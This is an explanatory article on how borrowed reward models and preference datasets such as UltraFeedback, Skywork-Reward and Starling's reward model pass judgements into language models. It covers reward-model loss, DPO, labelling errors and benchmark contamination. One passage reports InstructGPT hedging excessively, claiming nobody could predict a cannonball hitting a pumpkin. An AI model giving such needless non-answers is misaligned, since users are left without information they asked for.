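# How borrowed reward models and preference datasets shape the values of language models

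## What reward models and preference datasets do, and how values can enter through them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers. A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two answers, one of them marked as better. Developers use them late in a chatbot's development, when it already writes fluently, to settle how it should answer. Many developers don't make their own, but train their model with a reward model or dataset published by another company or university, sometimes in another country. Both reflect judgements about what a good answer is, so a chatbot can end up with judgements that its developer never examined.

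### From text predictor to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model can continue a text, but it often fails to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more writing assignments of the same sort, which is a sensible continuation if the request came from a school worksheet. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, wrote the story.

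That further training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI's contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the model learned to imitate them. Preference training came next. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. The language model then answered about 31,000 prompts while the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A language model being trained this way is usually called the policy.

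Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Training that model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computing work), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The origin of the data used in this final stage matters because a comparatively small amount of it changed how the whole model behaved.

Training recipes have grown longer since 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a common sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Checkable tasks do not settle which of two explanations is kinder, or how to describe a politician. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. Here, a model's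 values are its steady tendencies to favour one kind of answer over another in those cases.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels record only which answer the labeller thought was better, so both answers may be right or both may be wrong.

To turn such pairs into scores, developers mostly use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. The reward model learns by making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the dataset:

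loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and r(x, y) the score that the reward model gives to answer y. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a labeller picks y⁺ is 50%. If y⁺ scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss is about 0.13. If y⁻ scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and training would raise the score of y⁺ relative to that of y⁻.

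This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score for a prompt changes nothing. A score of 7 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. As Lambert points out, the score also combines everything that influenced the labeller, including helpfulness, tone, length, the labeller's own culture and the layout of the labelling screen.

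Developers usually make a reward model from an existing language model, called its base model, by replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. The base model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning.

The labeller can also be a model judge, a language model that is given written instructions and picks or scores answers. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, trace the practice to Anthropic's work of 2022, in which a model labelled answers for harmlessness while people labelled them for helpfulness. A judge can label the pairs used to train a reward model, or it can replace the reward model. According to Lambert, human labels tend to be noisy with little bias and model labels the reverse, and judges tend to favour answers like their own. This difference matters for the spread of values because random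 errors largely cancel over a hundred thousand pairs, while a consistent bias adds up.

### What a reward does to the policy

A policy that chased the highest score without restraint would drift into odd text that the reward model has never seen and scores badly. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from. The policy maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ start)

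where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(policy(y|x)/start(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

policy(y|x) ∝ start(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This gives the best policy because, when r/β is written as the logarithm of exp(r/β), the objective equals −β times the divergence between the policy and this reweighted starting model, plus a constant. The objective is therefore largest when the divergence is smallest, which happens when the two are equal.

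Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The starting model gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the reward model scores the second 2 points higher. The odds of the second answer start at 1 to 4. Setting β = 1 multiplies those odds by exp(2), about 7.4, which makes them 1.85 to 1, or a probability of about 65%. With β = 5, the multiplier is exp(0.4), about 1.5, and the probability rises to only about 27%.

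So the same reward model, giving the same scores, reverses the policy's usual answer in one training run and barely changes how often the policy gives it in another. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had given the second answer once in a thousand times, that answer would end below 1% even with β = 1. Real training only approximates the formula, since it stops after a limited number of steps on a limited set of prompts. But the formula shows why nobody can infer a finished model's values from its reward model alone.

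### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. If the best policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the best policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( policy(y|x)/start(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the policy itself:

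loss = −log σ( β · log[policy(y⁺|x)/start(y⁺|x)] − β · log[policy(y⁻|x)/start(y⁻|x)] )

Each term β · log[policy/start] is an answer's implicit reward, which measures how much more or less likely the policy makes that answer than the starting model did. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and adjusts the policy most on pairs where the rejected answer still has the higher implicit reward.

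DPO gives the same result in the earlier example. A reward gap of 2 corresponds to labellers who pick the second answer 88% of the time. With many such labels and β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the second answer has a probability of about 65%.

The loss depends on the margin between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that the probability of the chosen answers can fall this way in a real run. The lost probability must go to other answers, which no labeller has seen.

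DPO is stable and takes little compute. Lambert lists several open models from 2025 that used it, though he regards it as a way to get a good model rather than the best one. It also makes values harder to trace, because it trains the policy directly on the judgements in the dataset, with no separate reward model that outsiders could test by comparing its scores for answers they choose.

### Where an outsider's values can enter

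A preference component is the work of several hands, often in different organisations. OpenAI's account of InstructGPT is unusually frank about whose they were.

Whoever chooses the prompts decides which subjects the training covers. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and more than 96% were in English. The customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Leaving out a kind of prompt can also affect how a model behaves. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several possible reasons. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it accepted the premise because few training prompts contained false ones.

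Labellers can only choose between the answers they are shown, so if both answers share an assumption, the label can't remove it. In borrowed datasets, another company's model often wrote those answers. The source of the answers has more influence in direct preference optimization (DPO), because DPO trains the language model on the text of the answers itself.

Labellers choose the better answer, following instructions that someone else wrote. For InstructGPT, OpenAI employed about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. The resulting model hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict this. The researchers suspected that the instruction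 had caused the hedging, but they did not retrain the model without it to check.

The influence of individual labellers is less certain. OpenAI split its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This small drop suggests that the reward models learned more than one group's quirks. But all five groups had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the result is limited evidence about labellers in another country or a model judge.

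Developers then filter the data by dropping prompts, discarding pairs that look unreliable, or keeping only the answers that a reward model scores highly. The preferences built into a filter are harder to notice than a labeller's because the data that would reveal them has been removed.

Finally, values can enter through the language model that the reward model is built from. That model has already learned associations during pretraining and fine-tuning, and a few tens of thousands of preference pairs may not overwrite them. A team could write and label every pair itself and still inherit some values from the company whose model it started from.

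### Why developers borrow, and what they do with the parts

Developers borrow reward models and preference data largely to save money. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at about $1 to $10 or more, and of one from a model at under a cent. The chapter on preference data in the online edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a small contract with a labelling company as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with much of the early data thrown away. New customers may struggle to get a contract, and the standard terms often forbid publishing the data. Many new teams instead use model-labelled data or a ready-made reward model. UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward, both assembled in China, are two available options. Developers can choose a reward model quickly from public leaderboards such as RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model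 scores the better of two answers higher. Lambert calls that accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since it does not measure how good a policy trained with the reward model will be. Developers also cannot learn from a high rank which way the model leans on questions that the benchmark leaves out.

Preference data works best when the answers come from the policy being trained or a closely related model, but a downloaded dataset contains other models' answers. A downloaded reward model avoids this problem because it can score whatever the policy writes.

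Zhong and colleagues divide the uses of reward models into three: training the policy, ranking several answers to the same prompt, and selecting data for later training. Unlike training under a KL penalty, ranking depends only on which answer scores highest, not on the size of the gap. If the policy that gives its second answer 20% of the time writes four answers, and the reward model scores the second answer higher, that answer is chosen whenever it appears at least once, which is 59% of the time. This is true whether its score is higher by a hundredth of a point or by 2 points. Ranking answers while a chatbot is in use changes what users read without changing the policy, but the preference becomes part of the policy if the developer then trains on the winning answers.

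Each borrowed part therefore raises three questions: where did it come from, what values does it encode, and did those values reach the policy? Records can show where it came from, but they are sparse. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Finding the values requires testing the reward model or reading the dataset. Whether they reached the policy depends on the training prompts, how often the starting model gave the favoured answer, and β, so the only way to find out is to test the finished policy, preferably alongside a copy trained without the borrowed part.

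## Two preference collections assembled in China and used abroad: UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward

UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward are free preference datasets assembled by Chinese teams. A team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing published UltraFeedback in 2023. Skywork AI, part of the Beijing company Kunlun, published the Skywork-Reward dataset in 2024, along with two reward models trained on it. Both teams described their sources in enough detail for outsiders to trace most of the prompts, answers and labels to the people or models that produced them, and many came from American language models.

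### GPT-4 as the judge in UltraFeedback

Most of the open preference datasets available in 2023 had human labels, and these datasets were mostly small or limited to one kind of task. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 for the labelling instead. Most of the team worked at Tsinghua, and others came from Renmin University, the University of Illinois and the Chinese companies ModelBest, Ping An and Tencent. Chinese state research funds supported the work.

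The UltraFeedback team took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. About 10,000 each came from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, whose prompts language models wrote or rewrote. Most of the rest came from FLAN, a Google collection of language tasks. The remainder came from FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because they believe a common myth. The team did not set out to include conversations about safety.

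For each prompt, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool had three commercial American models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard), ten models from Meta's LLaMA family or built on it, and four others, including Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. They mixed large and small models from the same family so that no one writing style would always go with good answers. They also told each model to aim for a quality such as honesty, and GPT-4 wrote most of these instructions. The models produced 255,864 answers.

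GPT-4 scored the answers in two ways. It compared the four answers to each prompt side by side and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, following a written standard for each score and giving a reason for each rating. It also read each answer on its own, wrote a critique and gave an overall score. OpenAI's models scored highest on all four qualities. GPT-4's own answers were among those it scored, so it may have favored them, or OpenAI's models may have been the best of 2023.

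Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of three students on 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with a given student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another about 56% of the time. Ties counted as a third option, so random guessing would produce 33% agreement. GPT-4's choices were therefore about as typical as any student's. Three students are too few to show whose opinions GPT-4's choices reflect on questions that divide people.

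### Zephyr and Tülu 2

Two Western developers soon used the dataset to train well-known models. The AI platform Hugging Face trained Zephyr-7B-beta from a base model by the French company Mistral, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, trained Tülu 2 from Meta's Llama 2. Both ran DPO on UltraFeedback with nearly identical settings. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 2, compares the two models in Interconnects' *RLHF progress*.

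AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to judge whether a model's answer is better than one from an older OpenAI model. The largest Tülu 2 model gained five points on this test during its first pass through the data and four more during its second. GPT-4 had also rated the training data, which Lambert warns could be a form of contamination that is hard to measure. A model can do well on such a test by learning GPT-4's preferences, whether or not people share them.

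The two models still behaved differently despite sharing UltraFeedback. Zephyr was the outlier on ToxiGen, a test of how readily a model writes toxic text. Lambert links this to Hugging Face's filtering of the earlier fine-tuning data, which removed refusals and phrases such as "I don't have opinions". The base models also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

### Scoring errors in UltraFeedback

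To use UltraFeedback with DPO, developers usually keep two of the four answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three becomes the rejected one. Hugging Face ranked the answers by GPT-4's overall score.

In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software, sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by score and read the ones at the top. Some of the chosen answers were bad and had received highly negative critiques from GPT-4, yet the dataset gave them the maximum overall score of 10. Argilla first found hundreds of such cases and later identified about 2,000. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the company reported the bug on UltraFeedback's code page and told Hugging Face's team, which ran an extra experiment to check Argilla's remedy.

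The remedy was to ignore the overall score and rank answers by the average of GPT-4's four separate ratings. This changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. Two thousand errors would affect only about 3% of prompts, even if each belonged to a different one. Most of the changes must therefore come from ties or from inconsistencies between GPT-4's scores for the same answers under the two procedures. Developers who downloaded UltraFeedback probably didn't know they were choosing between two rather different sets of preferences.

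Argilla then trained Notus 7B, released on 1 December 2023, following Zephyr's recipe and changing only the preference data. Notus won 91.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, against 90.6% for Zephyr, and the two were level on MT-Bench, another chat test. Replacing half of the chosen answers therefore barely changed the scores that developers watched. In both tests GPT-4 judges general quality, so two models could have quite different values and still score alike.

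### Test questions in the training data

Cui and colleagues deliberately included every TruthfulQA question in UltraFeedback because the benchmark's reference answers helped GPT-4 judge whether a model's expressed confidence was justified. They checked for overlap with the three test sets in their own chat evaluation and removed 48 matching samples. They advised researchers to check for overlap with all other benchmarks before using the data.

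Zephyr and Tülu 2 were trained on UltraFeedback while it still contained TruthfulQA questions, and both achieved some of the best TruthfulQA scores among comparable models. Lambert reported the problem to Hugging Face's public leaderboard in a discussion titled *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models, and the discussion was later closed for inactivity. Argilla admitted that Notus had the same problem.

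Argilla's *preference datasets for dpo* lists a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts, and the Allen Institute also made one. Neither could change models already trained on the original. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a user named YodelJudo asked whether the developers of a model from the British company Stability AI had filtered the questions out or would retrain it on a cleaned copy. The overlap is a problem for anyone studying values because TruthfulQA was one of the few commonly used tests that measured anything close to honesty.

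### UltraFeedback against four other datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared UltraFeedback with four other open DPO datasets, keeping the training settings fixed. After supervised fine-tuning, a Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 50.1% over 14 benchmarks. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 51.4%, and a mixture called ORPO raised it to 52.1%. Nvidia's HelpSteer and a set of coding pairs each added less than half a point. TuluDPO, a later mixture from the Allen Institute that overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, raised the average most, to 54.0%. It also scored highest of the five datasets on the other seven models they tested.

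They then checked the labels with a reward model called FsfairX, which scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and the three other general datasets. The check was probably not fully independent, because FsfairX's makers trained it on a mixture of public preference data, and the mixture they published includes UltraFeedback and an earlier version of HelpSteer. If anything, this overlap should have raised the agreement.

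Djuhera and colleagues used these scores to build UltraMix, a selection from all five datasets that is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. They kept only pairs whose label matched FsfairX's ranking, and also filtered by prompt quality and task type. All eight models scored higher on average with UltraMix than with TuluDPO. The Llama model gained most on TruthfulQA, but that gain is reliable only if the copy of UltraFeedback they used had been cleaned. Because FsfairX helped determine which of the earlier judges' decisions were kept, UltraMix reflects its preferences as well as theirs.

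### The seven sources of Skywork-Reward

Skywork AI relied on a model's judgement in a similar way a year earlier. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) set out to show that a small, carefully selected dataset could produce a better reward model than a large one. They started with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and kept 81,973.

| Source | Maker | Pairs kept | Who wrote the answers | Who or what judged them |
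|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Nvidia, United States | 7,221 | People, five Nvidia models and Mixtral, a French model | People |
| OffsetBias | NCSOFT, South Korea | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | Allen Institute for AI, United States | 6,709 | Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 | People |
| Magpie Ultra | Argilla, Spain | 27,785 | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM |
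| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | University of Washington and Allen Institute, United States | 29,682 | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | University of Washington and Allen Institute, United States | 2,030 | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air | University of Washington and Allen Institute, United States | 42 | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM |

None of the seven makers is Chinese. The four Magpie sets supplied 73% of the pairs, and no person wrote or labelled anything in them. Magpie gave a Llama model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generated a plausible request and then answered it. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 at the University of Illinois, scored five answers to each request. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. ArmoRM was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so some of GPT-4's judgements indirectly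 influenced Skywork's collection.

Liu and colleagues also used ArmoRM's scores to decide which Magpie pairs to keep. They averaged the scores of each pair's two answers, then took the top 30% of pairs about mathematics and coding and the top 10% of everything else. Half of the selected Magpie pairs were about mathematics. ArmoRM tended to rate answers by the smallest Llama model above those by larger ones, which the team attributed to a bias in ArmoRM. They subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the smallest model's pairs and 0.05 from those of Llama 3 70B, so that the ranking matched their view of which models were stronger.

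The resulting dataset was used to train two reward models, which started from instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. By October 2024, the larger reward model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard and the smaller ranked seventh.

### A reward model that selected its own safety data

The safety pairs came from WildGuardMix, which contains harmful and harmless prompts, each with answers that comply and answers that refuse. Liu and colleagues used a rule to turn these into preference pairs, marking the refusal as the chosen answer for harmful prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and the helpful answer as the chosen one for harmless prompts, such as a request for a cake recipe.

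The Skywork team trained an early version of the reward model on the other datasets and tested it on the safety pairs. It already ranked most of the straightforward pairs correctly, so the team dropped those and concentrated on the adversarial pairs, in which the prompt's purpose is disguised or the prompt only looks dangerous. Training on all of the adversarial pairs raised the model's safety scores but lowered its general performance by more. The team therefore kept only the adversarial pairs that the early version had ranked correctly, which improved safety scores with almost no loss in general performance.

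Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair that a model ranks correctly has a loss below 0.69, the value when both answers score the same. The filter removed the pairs with higher losses, which would have corrected the early model most. Some of them probably had wrong labels, and removing those was sensible. Others may have been disguised harmful requests for which the early model scored compliance higher, or innocent ones for which it scored refusal higher. The filter could not distinguish these from labelling mistakes. So the early model, which had learned mainly from ArmoRM's judgements of Llama's answers, determined which hard cases remained to train its successor. Liu and colleagues explain the method, but the finished dataset does not include the rejected pairs.

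### Overlap with RewardBench

While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra seemed to overlap with the benchmark. The team suspected that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on these prompts. A model asked to invent a user's request can reproduce one from its training data, which would have put test questions into Skywork's data without anyone copying them.

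A script that looks for matching runs of more than seven words found 5,402 affected prompts in the dataset. Skywork removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and published the remaining 77,000 or so as version 0.2. The script still found 445 affected prompts in that version. It also found them in other datasets, with 15,349 in a popular mixture of 700,000 pairs and 2,394 in Nectar.

Both of Skywork's reward models scored slightly higher on RewardBench after retraining on version 0.2, although removing contaminated pairs should lower a score. The larger model rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the smaller from 92.5 to 93.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs had labels that conflicted with RewardBench's labels. A model trained on such pairs may have learned to prefer the wrong reply to prompts that also appear in the benchmark.

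After they filtered the data further with several language models and added some discarded pairs, the larger model scored 96.8. They held that version back, partly because they could not tell whether the higher score came from overfitting to the benchmark.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

For the far larger second generation, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and used 26 million of them to train eight reward models. Some of the models are built on Meta's Llama and others on Qwen3, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

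The first stage started from version 0.2 of the old dataset. A language model described each pair, including how controversial the question was, and drafted a guideline for judging it. Human annotators corrected these notes and chose the better answer, following a protocol with separate guidance for different levels of controversy. They could use search engines and chatbots but could not let a chatbot decide.

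A reward model then predicted the human choices, and its mistakes determined what to label next. When the model gave the answer people preferred a probability p of 0.5 or less, the system fetched up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. When p was higher, it fetched 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a correct prediction with p = 0.95 brought in one. A group of language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human decisions as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

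The second stage involved no hand labelling. Skywork used the best reward model from the first stage to check tens of millions of further pairs, and kept those whose labels the model predicted confidently without further checks. A second reward model, trained only on the human-verified data, also helped with the selection. Skywork's annotators thus had much more influence than anyone at the company had over the first dataset, since their choices guided the language models, then the reward model, and through it the selection of millions of other pairs.

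Outsiders cannot inspect the resulting data because Skywork has not released it. Wang (2025) raised this objection in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, soon after the models were released, and also tested whether the strongest model, a Llama version trained on all 40 million pairs, had overfitted to the benchmark JudgeBench. Part of JudgeBench includes an instruction to repeat the letter of the final answer five times. Wang deleted that instruction and the repeated letters, which do not affect whether an answer is correct. The strongest model's accuracy fell by 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%, while the accuracy of four other Skywork models fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points.

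That suggests the strongest model had learned something specific to the benchmark. The test has only 154 examples, so the drop amounts to about 21 of them, and Wang says the drop does not prove contamination. Wang also helped create HelpSteer2 and so works on competing reward models, though anyone can repeat the test.

### Whether the builder's country reveals the values

Someone choosing between preference datasets might infer a dataset's values from its builder's country. The chains below trace UltraFeedback into Zephyr, and the first generation of Skywork-Reward as far as the records go.

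| Step | UltraFeedback | Skywork-Reward v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Six public datasets, many of whose prompts came from ChatGPT users or language models | Mostly written by Llama models |
| ↓ Answers | 17 models, 13 of them commercial American models or members of the LLaMA family | Mostly Llama models, with some by OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and others |
| ↓ Judgement | GPT-4, using criteria written by the Tsinghua-led team | Mostly ArmoRM, with GPT-4 and people for the rest |
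| ↓ Selection | Hugging Face, which made one pair per prompt from GPT-4's overall scores | Skywork, using ArmoRM's scores and its own early reward model |
| ↓ Starting model | Mistral 7B, from France, after supervised fine-tuning | Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1, which became the reward models |
| ↓ Policy | Zephyr-7B-beta | Whichever model a developer trains with the reward model, or whose answers it ranks |

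For both collections, American models wrote most of the answers and made most of the judgements. The Chinese teams decided what to ask for and what to keep, and those decisions matter. Cui and colleagues chose the four qualities that GPT-4 rated and left out safety, and Skywork filled half of its Magpie selection with mathematics. But neither choice seems particularly Chinese, and a team in California might easily have made the same ones.

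*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) provides a rough test of whether a scorer's country of origin matters. It compares three scorers' judgments with the labels on 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2, built in China, agreed with 73.0% of the labels, and ArmoRM, built in the United States, agreed with 74.6%. The third scorer, the part of ArmoRM that judges only safety, agreed with just 45.2%. It was trained on BeaverTails, a safety dataset made at Peking University. In this test, agreement depended far more on the quality being judged than on where the scorer was built.

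The agreement between the first two is less impressive than it looks, because ArmoRM was trained on UltraFeedback and ArmoRM's labels dominate the data Skywork-Reward-V2 started from. The safety result, 45.2%, is somewhat below chance, and *Helpful or Safe?* presents it as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness over safety. That interpretation needs care because few UltraFeedback prompts raise any safety question, and a safety score measures little when the prompt asks for a poem. Random pairs also seldom touch on subjects such as Taiwan or religion, where one would most expect a builder's country to matter.

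The builder's country is a poor guide to the values in these two collections, at least in their original forms. But those values may not be simply American either, because OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT included people in Southeast Asia, and a model's opinions need not match those of the country where its developer is based. The builder's country may be a better guide to Skywork-Reward-V2, in which the company's annotators and, for some versions, a Chinese base model played a larger part.

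Both collections remained in use in 2026. *Helpful or Safe?* still called UltraFeedback widely used, and the Allen Institute has reused its prompts for the more recent Olmo 3. Skywork's influence is easiest to see among other reward models. Some researchers have trained reward models on its pairs to study the effect of the base model. Liu and colleagues found that by 2025, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built directly or indirectly on the first Skywork-Reward models or used very similar training data. A developer who compares several highly ranked reward models may therefore be comparing closely related models, and their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

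## The Starling reward model: opinions about countries that did not reach the finished model

Starling offered one of the first chances to check whether a policy shares the preferences of the reward model used to train it. In November 2023, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released both Starling's reward model and the chatbot they had trained with it. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found that the reward model ranked countries much as Americans do, while the chatbot's ranking stayed close to that of the model it started from.

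### A reward model and a policy from different families

GPT-4 made the judgements behind Starling by scoring the answers in Nectar, the preference dataset. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* describes Nectar as 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, from models that included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Seven answers form 21 pairs, which gives about 3.8 million comparisons. According to berkeley-nest's model card, *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, the reward model started from Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. Llama 2 7B Chat had already been through preference training.

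The policy started from OpenChat 3.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Zhu, Frick and colleagues report in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* that the policy's MT-Bench score rose from 7.81 to 8.09 and its AlpacaEval score from 88.5% to 92.0%. GPT-4 is the judge in both tests, so the policy picked up some of what GPT-4 rewards. Because training changed the policy, any failure to pass on opinions about countries needs another explanation.

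### Ranking 181 countries by reward

To find questions that invite an opinion about a country, Ryan and colleagues searched AskReddit, an online question forum, for phrases such as "best country" and "worst country". They kept 554 questions after dropping duplicates and questions with a factual answer. The questions included which country has the best flag or coffee, which is the worst governed, and which will start the next world war. ChatGPT wrote an answer template for each question, with a gap for the country's name, and the researchers filled the gap with each of 181 countries.

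The reward model scored all 181 answers to each question. Because scores are not comparable between prompts, Ryan and colleagues converted them to ranks, with 1 for the highest, and averaged each country's ranks over all the questions. They inverted the ranks for the 231 questions about something bad, because a high reward for calling a country badly governed counts against that country.

Morocco came first and the United States second, followed by Slovenia and New Zealand. Western Sahara came last, just below North Korea and Turkmenistan. Countries in central Africa and the Middle East tended to rank low.

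The researchers then compared the reward model's ranking of countries with two Gallup polls, in which about a thousand American adults said how favourably they viewed some 20 countries. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The reward model's order had a correlation of 0.926 with the 2017 poll and 0.849 with the 2023 poll.

These figures are very high, but they cover only a small part of the 181-country ranking. A country placed at random would have an average rank of 91. Britain, the reward model's favourite among the countries compared, averaged 67.6 and North Korea averaged 152.1, so the dislikes were stronger than the likes. The full ranking looks less American, with Botswana fifth, Senegal seventh and Canada 49th. Ryan and colleagues also did not compare the ranking with polls from outside the United States. Canadians or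 Japanese might put North Korea last too, so the correlation shows that the model agrees with Americans, but not that its opinions are distinctively American.

### The policy kept its family's ranking

A chatbot does not output scores, so Ryan and colleagues ranked countries by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. If a sentence praising Italian coffee has low perplexity, the model would readily write it. They ranked countries this way for nine language models: Llama 2, Mistral 7B, and versions of each after fine-tuning and after preference training.

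Models built on the same base model ranked the countries in much the same order. This was true of the Mistral models, including OpenChat, Zephyr and the Starling policy, and of the Llama 2 models. The Starling reward model's ranking correlated poorly with all nine models' rankings, including that of the policy trained on its rewards. Zephyr and Tülu 2, which were trained on UltraFeedback with DPO instead of reinforcement learning, also stayed close to their base models.

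Perplexity also depends on how often a country's name appears in ordinary text, which weakens the comparison. The reward model's ranking of countries correlated poorly even with that of Llama 2 Chat, the model it started from. Suppose a starting model is 50 times as likely to name France as Bhutan when someone asks where to go on holiday, and the reward model scores Bhutan one point higher. With β = 1, ideal training would divide that ratio by exp(1), about 2.7, leaving France about 18 times as likely. The two countries would stay in the same order even though the reward had its full effect.

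A sharper test would correlate the reward model's scores with the change in each answer's log-probability from OpenChat to the Starling policy (the implicit reward divided by β). Ryan and colleagues did not report such a test. Their result makes it very unlikely that the whole ranking transferred, but their analysis could have missed a small shift toward it.

### Why the ranking may not have transferred

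Ryan and colleagues suggest that the policy kept its old ranking because preference training contained no such questions. In the KL-penalised formula, the reward reweights the answers to one prompt at a time, but training maximises an average over a particular collection of prompts. If that collection has no question about which country has the best coffee, the reward model never scores an answer to one, and the high score it would give Morocco does not affect the average.

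The KL penalty also contributes nothing on questions that training leaves out, so it does not keep the policy's answers to them from changing. Training on other prompts can still change those answers, since the same weights produce all of them. But there is no particular reason for that change to follow how the reward model rates countries.

This explanation is plausible, though Ryan and colleagues state it conditionally and give no count of the country questions in Nectar. Starling's developers credit ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two collections of real conversations, so Nectar's 183,000 prompts probably include some about where to go on holiday. The policy's model card does not list the prompts the developers used for reinforcement learning. Even if these included a few dozen questions about countries, those questions would have had little influence compared with the rest.

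Ryan and colleagues worked with checkpoints that other people had released, so they could not retrain OpenChat with a different reward model, or with country questions added, and compare the results. They also probed only one reward model, paired with one policy, and the pairing may matter. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models favour the writing styles of certain models, and warns that a policy may receive inflated rewards if its reward model favours the style of the policy's base model. Starling's reward model and policy were built on different base models.

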